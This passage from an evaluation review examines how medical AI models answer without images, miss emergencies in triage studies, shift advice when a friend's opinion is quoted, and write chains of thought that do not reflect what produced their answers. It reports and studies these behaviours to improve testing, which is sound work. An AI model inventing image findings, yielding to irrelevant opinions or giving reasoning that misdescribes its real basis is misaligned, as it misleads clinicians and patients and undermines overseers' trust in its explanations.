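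Mirages can also score well. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. This measure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks has yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images could keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 52%, which is still large.

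The paper also states that every model's accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. By its own counts, this is wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 37.9% without images on the same benchmark and gained 39.9 points with them.

ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues removed the X-rays and trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 of the questions. On a held-out test set, it beat every leading model that was given the X-rays and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on the test questions beforehand. It must have learned a shortcut, predicting answers from regularities in the benchmark's questions and options.

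This is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of reading X-rays. It is weaker evidence about the other models. Like the radiologists, they had not studied 100,000 practice questions, and they may well have used the X-rays.

### Why telling a model to guess lowers its score

To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, one of the three, the instruction lowered the score in 23 of 30 subjects and raised it in 5. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

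Their explanation is that the model works in two ways. When told the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from what the question explicitly states. Otherwise it proceeds as if the image were there, and inventing a plausible image brings in learned associations about how such questions usually go. For the man with urethritis, a model told that the smear is missing might weigh his sexual history, while one that isn't told might invent a smear showing the white cells that usually accompany this kind of question, and get the answer right.

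The researchers inferred this from scores and did not examine the model's internal workings. The score could also have dropped because the added instruction asked the model to write out its reason, or because it contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the image. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who asks only for guesses will underestimate how many questions the model can answer without the image.

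Asadi and colleagues suggest deleting every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly after the image is silently removed. This deleted about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. Many of the deleted questions may have been sound, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The filter also keeps questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer. That is probably why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining questions in a microscopy benchmark, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filtered scores are useful for comparing those models with each other, the only use the researchers recommend, but they don't measure how well a model reads images.

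*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests why models learn to ignore images. Training rewards a model for predicting the right answer, so if the text of a question predicts the answer almost as well as the text and image together, a model that ignores the image does almost as well as one that uses it. More data of the same kind won't change that. The training data also never include questions with a missing or mismatched image, so the model gets no practice in declining to answer. The size of the problem depends heavily on the subject. Across the ten areas in the paper, images added from 1.2 to 77.3 points of accuracy.

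The paper also proposes that a model given no image describes the kind that would be likely based on its training data. People tend to keep and publish images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why Gemini 3 Pro reported so much disease.

### Swapping the image

For their 40 swapped questions, the Microsoft researchers replaced each image with one that supported a different option and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers and scored much lower, so GPT-5 was using many of the new images. The researchers attribute the fall to learned associations between particular images and answers. This is plausible for published journal photographs, which a model could have seen in training alongside the diagnosis.

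The new images may also have been harder to read. GPT-5 scored 83.3% on these 40 questions with their original images but 66.3% on the 175 questions that clinicians had selected, which suggests that the original images were unusually easy. If the replacements were as hard as the images in the larger set, that alone would account for about 17 points of the 32-point drop.

Swapping an image can also create a mismatch, because the text still describes the original patient. The urethritis vignette suits a swap, since the man's history fits gonorrhoea as well as chlamydia. But if a vignette describes a painful, blistering rash in a band on one side of the chest, and the evaluator replaces the photograph of shingles with one of ringworm, a good doctor might suspect that someone had mixed up the photographs. As with edited text, clinicians should answer both versions first, and the evaluator should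 count cases where the model repeats the old answer separately from those where it gives a new wrong one.

Swapping in a random patient's image is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) did this with yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray shows a particular finding. MedGemma 27B changed its answer after only 19.6% of swaps, and it gave the same answer 85.0% of the time when a plain grey image replaced the X-ray. Even a perfect reader would rarely change its answer after a swap, because most findings are absent from most X-rays. If a finding appears in 10% of them, the right answer differs between two random patients only 18% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to separate the swaps that change the right answer from those that don't before concluding from the swap rate that the model barely uses the image.

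### Rewording the question

PSF-Med mainly tests whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. It pairs 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam with 92,856 paraphrases. A model might answer "no" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "yes" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", although the two questions mean the same thing. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that rewording changed about 3% to 37% of answers, depending on the model and the source of the X-rays. Swapping in a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers. Reframing the question, for example from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", changed 25% to 35%.

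Some of those reframings may not be equivalent. "Any sign of" requires less evidence for a "yes", so a careful radiologist looking at a faint shadow could answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. A language model checked the paraphrases, and a second model agreed with it on 458 of 500, but clinicians did not formally review them.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also argue that models with steadier answers tend to rely less on the image. Their example is MedGemma 27B, which had a flip rate of 9.4% on questions about whether a finding is present, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma 4B. But in their main results on films from the same Boston hospital, the 27B model had the higher flip rate, 10.6% compared with 6.7%, so the trade-off is doubtful. Steady answers can still be wrong. A version of MedGemma 4B with extra training had the lowest flip rate on the Boston films, 3.3%,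 but got only 40.0% of the Spanish questions right.

Researchers looked for the cause of the flips in MedGemma 4B's answers with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into separate features. Feature 3818 was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is there evidence of X?" and nearly inactive for casual ones such as "Can you see X?". Formal wording made the model more inclined to answer "no". The feature responded to tone more than to particular words, since the casual question "Any evidence of X here?" barely activated it despite containing the word "evidence".

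They then took 158 cases in which a paraphrase had flipped the answer and removed the change in this feature. On average, this undid 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no", and it restored the original answer in 23 cases. Turning the feature off for every question cut the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while turning off a random feature had no effect. This is good causal evidence that the tone of a question, which is unrelated to the patient's lungs, affects some of the model's answers. But the experiments covered only one small model, and most of the flips remain unexplained.

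A cruder fix, rewriting every question in the form "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", worked nearly as well. It cut the flip rate to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. But it barely increased the model's reliance on the image. MedGemma 4B still gave the same answer to a grey rectangle as to the real X-ray 65.9% of the time, compared with 66.4% before the rewording.

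## Telling a failure of the model from a failure of the test

A low score can come from a weak model, a badly built test or both. In 2026, two research teams used many of the same cases and disagreed about whether chatbots miss medical emergencies. Their dispute is about triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), but the checks that help settle it also apply to tests of diagnosis.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI had launched two days earlier. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results and vital signs. They ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as poor insurance, and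 whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion of how serious the problem was. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one letter:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book an appointment in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

Three physicians set the right answer for each vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning it chose a less urgent level than the physicians did. The other person's opinion shifted its advice in borderline cases, with an odds ratio of 11.7, while race and sex had no significant effect. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) publicly reported that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. According to Pulse, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how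 people typically use the product.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (March 2026) that the test had produced much of the failure. They have since added a second study that partly contradicts their first, and narrowed the title and conclusions. They tested general-purpose models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region.

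### Counting the emergencies

The 52% error rate represents 33 wrong answers out of 64, all from only four vignettes about two patients. One was having an asthma attack, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Without it, the error rate would be 5 in 32, or 16%.

The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that a reviewer questioned the number of emergencies before publication. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It answered all 128 prompts correctly. Adding these to the original cases lowers the error rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192 answers). Neither figure estimates how often the tool misses real emergencies, because both depend heavily on which conditions the researchers chose.

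The reviewer also objected that 960 prompts are not 960 separate tests if most of the variations don't affect the answer. An evaluator should therefore state how many different patients each percentage covers, and report each patient's results separately when there are only a few.

### Letters and free text

In their first study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models 17 new scenarios. They ran one of these, an asthma attack, 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times allowing free text. When limited to a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 always recommended it in both formats.

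This apparent evidence against making models answer with a letter depended on how the researchers had worded the case. When they kept the letter format but rewrote the case in a patient's language, GPT-5.2 went from 0 correct answers out of 5 to 4, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 5 to 0. Free-text answers were also no longer better on the original symptoms-only asthma vignette. When the prompt contained only the patient's message, all five models recommended something less urgent than emergency care, including two that had chosen the emergency department when they had to pick a letter.

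The second study tested six models on the original 60 vignettes and ran most prompts twice. With the original wording, the models scored 81.8% when they chose a letter and 80.6% when they answered in free text. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as natural messages from a patient, the scores were 84.4% with a letter and 78.7% in free text. This 5.7-point gap is statistically significant on McNemar's test, although the test treats answers about the same scenario as independent.

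In the second study, free text did worse than the exact original prompt, whereas in the first it beat the forced format by 6.4 points. The first study removed the instructions and the answer format together, and used scenarios drafted by a language model. The second study is better evidence because it used the disputed cases and tested the wording and the format separately.

The four emergency vignettes show how much the format matters. The table gives the number of answers that recommended the emergency department. Where there are two numbers, the two language models that judged the free text disagreed.

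| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, all conditions | Six models, original prompt | Six models, natural message, free text | Six models, natural message, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DKA, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
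| Under-triage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

Removing the forced letter therefore brought the error rate back to almost exactly the level that the first study had attributed to forcing one. The answer format matters, but its effect can go in either direction. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction also varied among small open models, and found signs of the effect at the point where a model selects its answer. With natural messages, Gemma 3 4B scored 16.7 points higher in free text than with a letter, while the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 10 points lower.

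The instructions around the case can affect the score just as much. GPT-5.3 Instant scored about 74% on the natural messages in free text. It scored 90% on a single run with an added instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and choose one of four levels of care. An evaluator should change one part of the prompt at a time and report the score for each version. Failure in every version is much better evidence of a clinical weakness than failure in only one.

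### Why advice to be seen today counted as an error

In the second study, every free-text answer that the judges marked as under-triage on the four emergency vignettes got a C. The scale has no level for being seen the same day between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours".

For the patient with symptoms of DKA but no measurements, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately and be seen today. They added that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if he couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. They often took "be seen today" as the main recommendation and scored it as C, even though waiting 48 hours would contradict the advice. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, all 12 answers were D.

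Many of the models' answers may have contained good advice that the scoring misjudged, but the experiment can't establish this, because the models produced a new response in each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that having to choose a letter may have changed the recommendation as well as the score.

Same-day advice also isn't always safe. A patient who checks his ketones and follows the whole plan should reach the emergency department in time, but one who remembers only "be seen today" may lose several hours. In about 60% of all the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% of the answers asked the patient a question. A test that stops after one message can't show what the model would do with the reply. The researchers suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model can ask questions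 and get the same information.

The judging problem doesn't directly explain the original 52%, because ChatGPT Health chose the letter C itself. The missing level could still have contributed. Several of the explanations for the asthma patient recommended "prompt" assessment, which could mean "today, but not necessarily in an emergency department", and no letter matched that.

A later study avoided this problem and still found that chatbots missed emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing problems, including 50 that called for immediate emergency care. The chatbots answered in free text, and the scale had a separate level for same-day care. When an answer contained several conditional recommendations, the graders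 scored the one that applied to the symptoms in the question.

ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These rates are rough, since 4 errors in 50 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. By the study's definitions, the models recommended same-day care in 14 of the 23 errors and something slower in the other 9. Some under-triage therefore remains when the scale includes a same-day option.

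### Disputed answers and altered cases

The asthma patient has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, but can still speak in full sentences. In the version with measurements, the patient can blow out air at only 62% of their best rate and has slightly raised carbon dioxide. Someone breathing hard would normally have low carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean the patient is tiring. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat this as impending respiratory failure. The clinician who audited the second study didn't share their view that the emergency department was the only right answer.

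The original panel was more lenient about some other serious conditions. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists both C and D as acceptable for appendicitis and for bleeding in the upper gut. If the panel had accepted both for asthma, all 28 asthma errors would have counted as correct. The case for D is strong when the model is given the carbon dioxide result. It is weaker in the symptoms-only version, which the researchers made by deleting the measurements while keeping the same reference answer.

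The same deletion also changed the advice in a non-urgent case. A patient with a sore throat and a negative strep test should stay at home, and ChatGPT Health gave that advice all 16 times. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor 13 times. The study scored those answers as errors, although a careful doctor might also want the test done.

After any vignette is edited, clinicians need to check that its reference answer still holds. In the second study, one physician reviewed all 60 rewritten vignettes and judged that 8 no longer signalled the same urgency, so the team replaced them before the final version. Another sensible precaution is to require every message to contain all the facts needed to set its triage level, as *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) did.

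The three physicians in the original study agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.90, but they all worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled, so other doctors might agree with them less. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior emergency physicians independently triaged 657 real cases and disagreed on 155 of them, with a kappa of 0.72. Some studies don't measure agreement. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of triage studies, found that some used a single nurse's decision or the researchers' own as the reference answer. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, a reporting framework from January 2026, includes the way studies assign reference answers among its four main criticisms of vignette tests.

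Evaluators also need to measure agreement among the people or models that grade the answers. The two judges in the second study disagreed on 11.5% of answers. For the emergency vignettes in free text, the under-triage rate was 54% by one judge's labels and 46% by the other's. Xiao and colleagues used two respiratory physicians who didn't know which model had written each response. The physicians' kappa for triage was 0.89, and a third physician settled their triage disagreements. Before testing, the team dropped 10 candidate questions for which it couldn't establish a stable reference answer.

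When clinicians still disagree about the right level of care, an evaluator can accept either level as correct or report the case separately, as with disputed edits.

### Repeated runs and a human comparison

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each exact prompt once, so they didn't directly measure how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. Testing each vignette under different conditions helps somewhat, since a vignette that fails 15 times in 16 is unlikely to have failed by chance. Xiao and colleagues asked every question twice, several days apart. For ChatGPT-5.5, 6% of the pairs of answers differed in a way that could change what a patient did, compared with 15% for Grok 4.1. Because they used consumer websites, some of those differences could reflect product updates rather than random variation.

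Asking a model how confident it is doesn't replace running the prompt again. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. Once the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty, ChatGPT Health's confidence didn't predict whether it was right either.

The original paper states that no experienced clinician would delay the under-triaged cases. That may be right, but the researchers didn't test it by having other clinicians answer the same prompts without the guidelines. Neither the reply nor Xiao and colleagues included a human comparison. Other studies suggest that people would make a fair number of errors:

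- In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same level as physicians for 53.1% of patients, while ChatGPT 4o did so for 76.1%.
- In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians classified heart risk in 30 vignettes. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.93.
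- *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites earlier studies in which laypeople chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time.

These figures can't serve as a baseline for ChatGPT Health because the cases and scales were different. A proper comparison would give the same messages to clinicians and to laypeople. The clinicians' answers would show how hard the cases are, and the laypeople's answers would show what patients might decide without the chatbot.

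### What the reply leaves standing

The reply weakens the 52% figure considerably, but several of the original findings still hold. ChatGPT Health failed to send the patient with DKA and blood results to the emergency department 5 times in 16. Nobody in the dispute questions the reference answer for that vignette, and some of the wrong answers mentioned early or mild DKA. The six models in the reply got it right in every run, so forcing a model to answer with a letter doesn't generally cause this error. But the reply tested them only on the basic version of the prompt, which ChatGPT Health had also answered correctly. The five failures occurred under other conditions, so the reply doesn't explain them.

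The findings about suicide-crisis warnings also stand. In one vignette about a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results, which don't make the patient safer. This is a clear failure of an invariance test, and no judge was needed to score the outcome. The reply didn't test the banner, which is part of the ChatGPT Health product. The banner appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. Six of the 14 described a patient who had thought of a specific method, which signals higher risk, and the banner appeared in only one of those.

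The original finding on race and sex remains inconclusive. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that ChatGPT Health showed "resistance" to demographic bias, but their data are compatible with anything from about 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more. When blood results showed diabetic ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients 4 times out of 8 and white patients once out of 8. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so it doesn't establish whether the model is biased.

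The evidence for anchoring, in which another person's opinion can sway a model, became stronger after the reply. In the original study, this opinion could be false reassurance, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious, or a false alarm. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses with such an opinion and 8 of 240 without one. The responses without an opinion give a rough measure of background variation, because they varied only in race, sex and barriers to care. Changes were about four times as common with an opinion, and the odds ratio of 11.7 is larger because it compares responses within the same vignette.

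The abstract attributes this to family or friends playing down symptoms, but the researchers tested more than that. Of all 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Of the 32 changed answers that followed an opinion, 30 were still within the range that physicians considered acceptable. In the clear cases, opinions had no significant effect, and under-triage was slightly less common with an opinion than without one. The original result therefore shows that opinions easily changed ChatGPT Health's answers when two answers were reasonable, but it does not show that reassurance made the model miss emergencies.

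The reply provides some evidence of the more dangerous effect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original symptoms-only vignettes for asthma and DKA under all 16 conditions on two models. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 13 of 16 responses when the prompt left out another person's opinion and in 3 of 16 when it included one. For DKA alone, the count fell from 8 of 8 to 1 of 8. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. The test covered only two vignettes and two models, and each prompt ran once, but a difference as large as Claude's is very unlikely to be noise. A friend's opinion adds almost nothing to what the symptoms show, so it shouldn't have changed the advice. The next test should separate reassuring opinions from alarming ones and repeat both on a wider range of undisputed emergencies.

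## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model's chain of thought isn't necessarily a record of how it reached the answer. Models have written confident findings for images that nobody attached, so clinical detail in an explanation doesn't show where the answer came from. A clinician reading Claude Opus 4.6's advice about diabetic ketoacidosis would have wanted to know that another person's opinion had changed it.

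### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful to what produced the answer. Suppose a model answers "chlamydia" for the man with urethritis and explains that white cells with a negative culture suggest an organism that lives inside cells. A doctor would accept this explanation because the medicine is sound, but it would not be faithful if the model had actually answered by remembering the question.

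Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the November version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain.

| Condition | What it requires | How the urethritis explanation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | Changing "the culture is empty" to "the culture grew bacteria" in the chain leaves the answer the same |
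| Causal dependence | The conclusion comes from the reasoning | The model had already settled on chlamydia, and the steps only justify it |
| Completeness | The chain includes every factor critical to the answer | It omits a colleague's remark in the prompt that swayed the model |
| Soundness | The steps meet the standards of correct reasoning | It claims that chlamydia grows on ordinary culture plates |

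Completeness requires a model to write out only the causes that mattered, not every internal calculation. Barez and colleagues call all four conditions jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. An accurate record of bad reasoning is still faithful, so it makes sense to test soundness separately.

Clinicians can read a model's written reasoning to judge whether it is sound. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025), medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps for 500 hard questions. Experts then scored the rationales of twelve models, from 0.45 out of 1 for Med42 70B to 0.76 for MedGemma 27B. When a judge model could see the expert steps, its scores correlated well with the experts' scores (0.68 to 0.87). Without those steps, the correlations were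 0.27 or lower, and the judge gave every model an average above 0.8. Asking a model whether a rationale looks right, without giving it expert steps, therefore probably measures plausibility rather than soundness.

Zhou and colleagues found correct answers with flawed reasoning, and a wrong answer with partly correct reasoning. Their scores can help find medical errors, but they don't measure whether the written reasoning produced the answer, since a model could write a perfect rationale for an answer it had memorised.

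Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as faithful without testing it. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought. Of the 35 papers on medicine, 14 treated the chain as an account of the model's own reasoning, and their methods or safety arguments would fail if it weren't one. GPT-4o did the initial sorting. In a random check of 100 papers from the whole set, it put 10 in this category that a human reader did not, so the 21.7% rate for the whole set may be too high. Barez and colleagues checked the medical papers more carefully, but 35 is a small sample.

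### Deleting or corrupting the written steps

The most direct test is to edit the written reasoning. The evaluator removes the final answer, deletes or changes a step, and has the model continue from the edited text. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that step to reach it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (August 2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered the written reasoning of 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They cut the reasoning short, deleted steps, changed numbers, inserted irrelevant sentences and swapped neighbouring steps. Average accuracy barely changed, staying within 1.6 percentage points of the original score for 11 of the 14 models. The researchers also compared step-by-step prompting with direct answers in nine open models (ones anyone can download). The median score was 0.4 points lower with step-by-step prompting.

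These results suggest that the models could answer most of the questions without an intact chain. They are weaker evidence that the models ignored the chain when they first wrote it. The question was still in the prompt, so a model could work out the answer again. Many of the edits were also mild, such as a reminder that "the order of operations applies here", which wouldn't mislead a doctor either. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers that cancel out.

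Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a model needs its chain of thought on hard problems, where it must store intermediate results, but not on easy ones. A small model answering multiple-choice questions from recall is a poor test of that view. Even if accuracy rises with a chain, its content may not be the reason. Some models do better when they produce meaningless filler such as dots, which gives them more computation before the answer. An evaluator can check for this by replacing the chain with filler of the same length.

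*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes three categories for a model's written chain of reasoning. In "genuine reasoning", the chain improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In "scaffolding", the chain improves accuracy but the steps are interchangeable. In "decoration", the chain doesn't improve accuracy and the individual steps don't matter. Deleting one step at a time can't distinguish scaffolding from decoration, so the evaluator also has to remove the whole chain.

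A more drastic edit would replace the chain with an argument for another diagnosis, such as an argument that the man has syphilis. If the model changed its answer to match, it might be relying on the chain as its own reasoning, or it might follow any argument it was given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) warns that such deference dominates these tests in medical models that read images. One control is to present the same argument as another person's opinion. If the answer changes just as often, the test has mostly measured how easily text persuades the model, rather than how the model uses its own reasoning.

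### Redacting the evidence that a step cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, March 2026) appears to test the effect of deleting reasoning steps in three commercial models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 100 MedQA questions, giving up to five reasoning steps for each. The researchers then redacted one step at a time and ran the model again. On average, 10% to 12% of the redactions changed the answer. Jiang and colleagues call the study the closest existing attempt to fill the gap in clinical tests of faithfulness.

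The printed prompts show that the researchers redacted text in the question rather than in the model's written reasoning. They told the model to support each step with an exact quotation from the question, then blacked out that quotation in the question. The test therefore measures whether the answer depends on a phrase in the case, much like the decisive edits described earlier. It doesn't show how removing a step of the reasoning would affect the answer.

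The example is a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The first redaction removes "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions his repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections. The silver hair and the blood cells also remain. A doctor would give the same diagnosis after this redaction, so an unchanged answer is not evidence against the model's explanation.

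The redactions harmed more predictions than they improved, although Afolabi and colleagues report the opposite, which they take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. They compare percentages of two groups of very different sizes, the answers that were originally right and those that were originally wrong. GPT-5 originally got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Redacting a step spoiled 5% of the right answers, or about five, and corrected 31% of the wrong ones, or between two and three. It therefore harmed about twice as many answers as it improved, which fits the fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. The same calculation gives more harm than improvement for the other two models.

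The study also doesn't measure how often answers change when the same input is run again. That ordinary variation could account for part of the 10% to 12%. It could also account for some of the repairs, since a model that got a question wrong may have been unsure to begin with.

### When several findings are each enough

The example of the boy points to a general problem with removing one piece of evidence at a time. Suppose a tired patient has three abnormal blood results: fasting glucose, glucose two hours after a sugary drink, and HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Each is high enough to make diabetes the best answer by itself. A model that uses all three will still answer "diabetes" when any one is missing, so removing them one at a time won't reveal that it uses them.

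The table compares four ways a model could have reached the answer. There are three ways to remove one result and three ways to remove two.

| What the answer depends on | Answer changes after removing one | Answer changes after removing two | Answer changes after removing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one result is enough | 0 of 3 times | 0 of 3 times | Yes |
| Only the HbA1c | 1 of 3 times | 2 of 3 times | Yes |
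| All three results are needed | 3 of 3 times | 3 of 3 times | Yes |
| A remembered question | 0 of 3 times | 0 of 3 times | No |

A model that used all the evidence and a model that used none both score zero when one result is removed at a time, but removing all three at once distinguishes them. The model that scores 100% on single removals would miss diabetes in any patient who lacked one of the tests, so it isn't necessarily better. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence, and suggest removing several at once.

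Removing several findings makes a case sparser and more unusual, so a model might change its answer because so much is missing rather than because it relied on those findings. To check for this, the evaluator can remove the same amount of irrelevant text from the original case and compare the results.

A model can also have more than one internal route to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model whose written reasoning explained that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 is 144. When researchers deleted that step, the model still answered 12. It might have recalled the fact, worked it out again or done both. Other experiments have found that when researchers block one internal route, another can take over. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the step wasn't necessary, but not whether the model used it.

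### Editing the question and reading the new chain

An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by changing a clinical detail in the question and reading both the new reasoning and the new answer. Xu and colleagues changed a patient's age or sex, negated phrases such as "reports fever", and replaced words such as "mild" and "acute" with their opposites. They recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. The results cover only the 11 open models, all small (7 to 14 billion parameters), because the researchers didn't save the new reasoning from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

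| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Keeping the original answer after the evidence changed was usually acceptable, so the 72.9% doesn't show that the models were wrong to keep their diagnoses. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither clinician's judgement ruled out the original answer. This figure includes questions they considered ambiguous. The evidence against the models is that their chains didn't mention the new fact.

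In one question, the researchers changed "Which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness?" to ask about chronic mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer, acetazolamide, and a clinician who read only that answer would have no reason to object. But the model's new chain of thought still discussed the acute condition.

Leaving a detail out is weaker evidence than getting it wrong in this way. A good doctor might not mention a patient's age if the answer doesn't depend on it. The evaluator should therefore check how often the chains mentioned the detail before the edit. A chain that mentioned the patient's age before the edit but not after is more suspicious than one that never mentioned it. Two of the models wrote only about 21 words on average, compared with about 160 across the panel, which left little room to discuss the change. Without those two, the figure is 68.5%.

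The result doesn't depend much on how the researchers detected a mention. Their main rule searched for the new word, or for any negation when the edit was a negation. In 122 chains that one of the researchers labelled by hand, about half of the mentions the rule counted were false alarms. A judge model that assessed the meaning agreed better with the hand labels. Using it gave an overall figure of 74.3%, although the figures for some individual models changed by almost 9 points.

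A model with a low rate of unchanged answers and unmentioned edits isn't necessarily more faithful. Meditron 7B had the lowest rate, 25.6%, mainly because it changed its answer without mentioning the edit 52.5% of the time. Across all 11 models, such unexplained changes made up 16.6% of the results. They may be a bigger worry than the 72.9% in which the answer stayed the same and the edit went unmentioned, because the original answer was nearly always still defensible. Two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them clinically harmful. In one of these, editing the patient's demographic details led the model to treat a sepsis-like illness as non-urgent.

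Xu and colleagues call the chains "decorative", meaning that the chains didn't drive the answers. They distinguish this from "unfaithful", which would also require a chain to misdescribe what did drive the answer. Their evidence is consistent with many of the chains being decorative, but it comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions and may not predict well how larger reasoning models handle a difficult patient.

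*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that the structure of models' written reasoning was inconsistent across clinically similar cases. Some variation is harmless, since two doctors can give their reasons for the same diagnosis in different orders. But if a model gives different reasons for diagnosing two nearly identical patients, a clinician shouldn't assume that either explanation describes how the model consistently makes the diagnosis.

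### Adding a hint to the prompt

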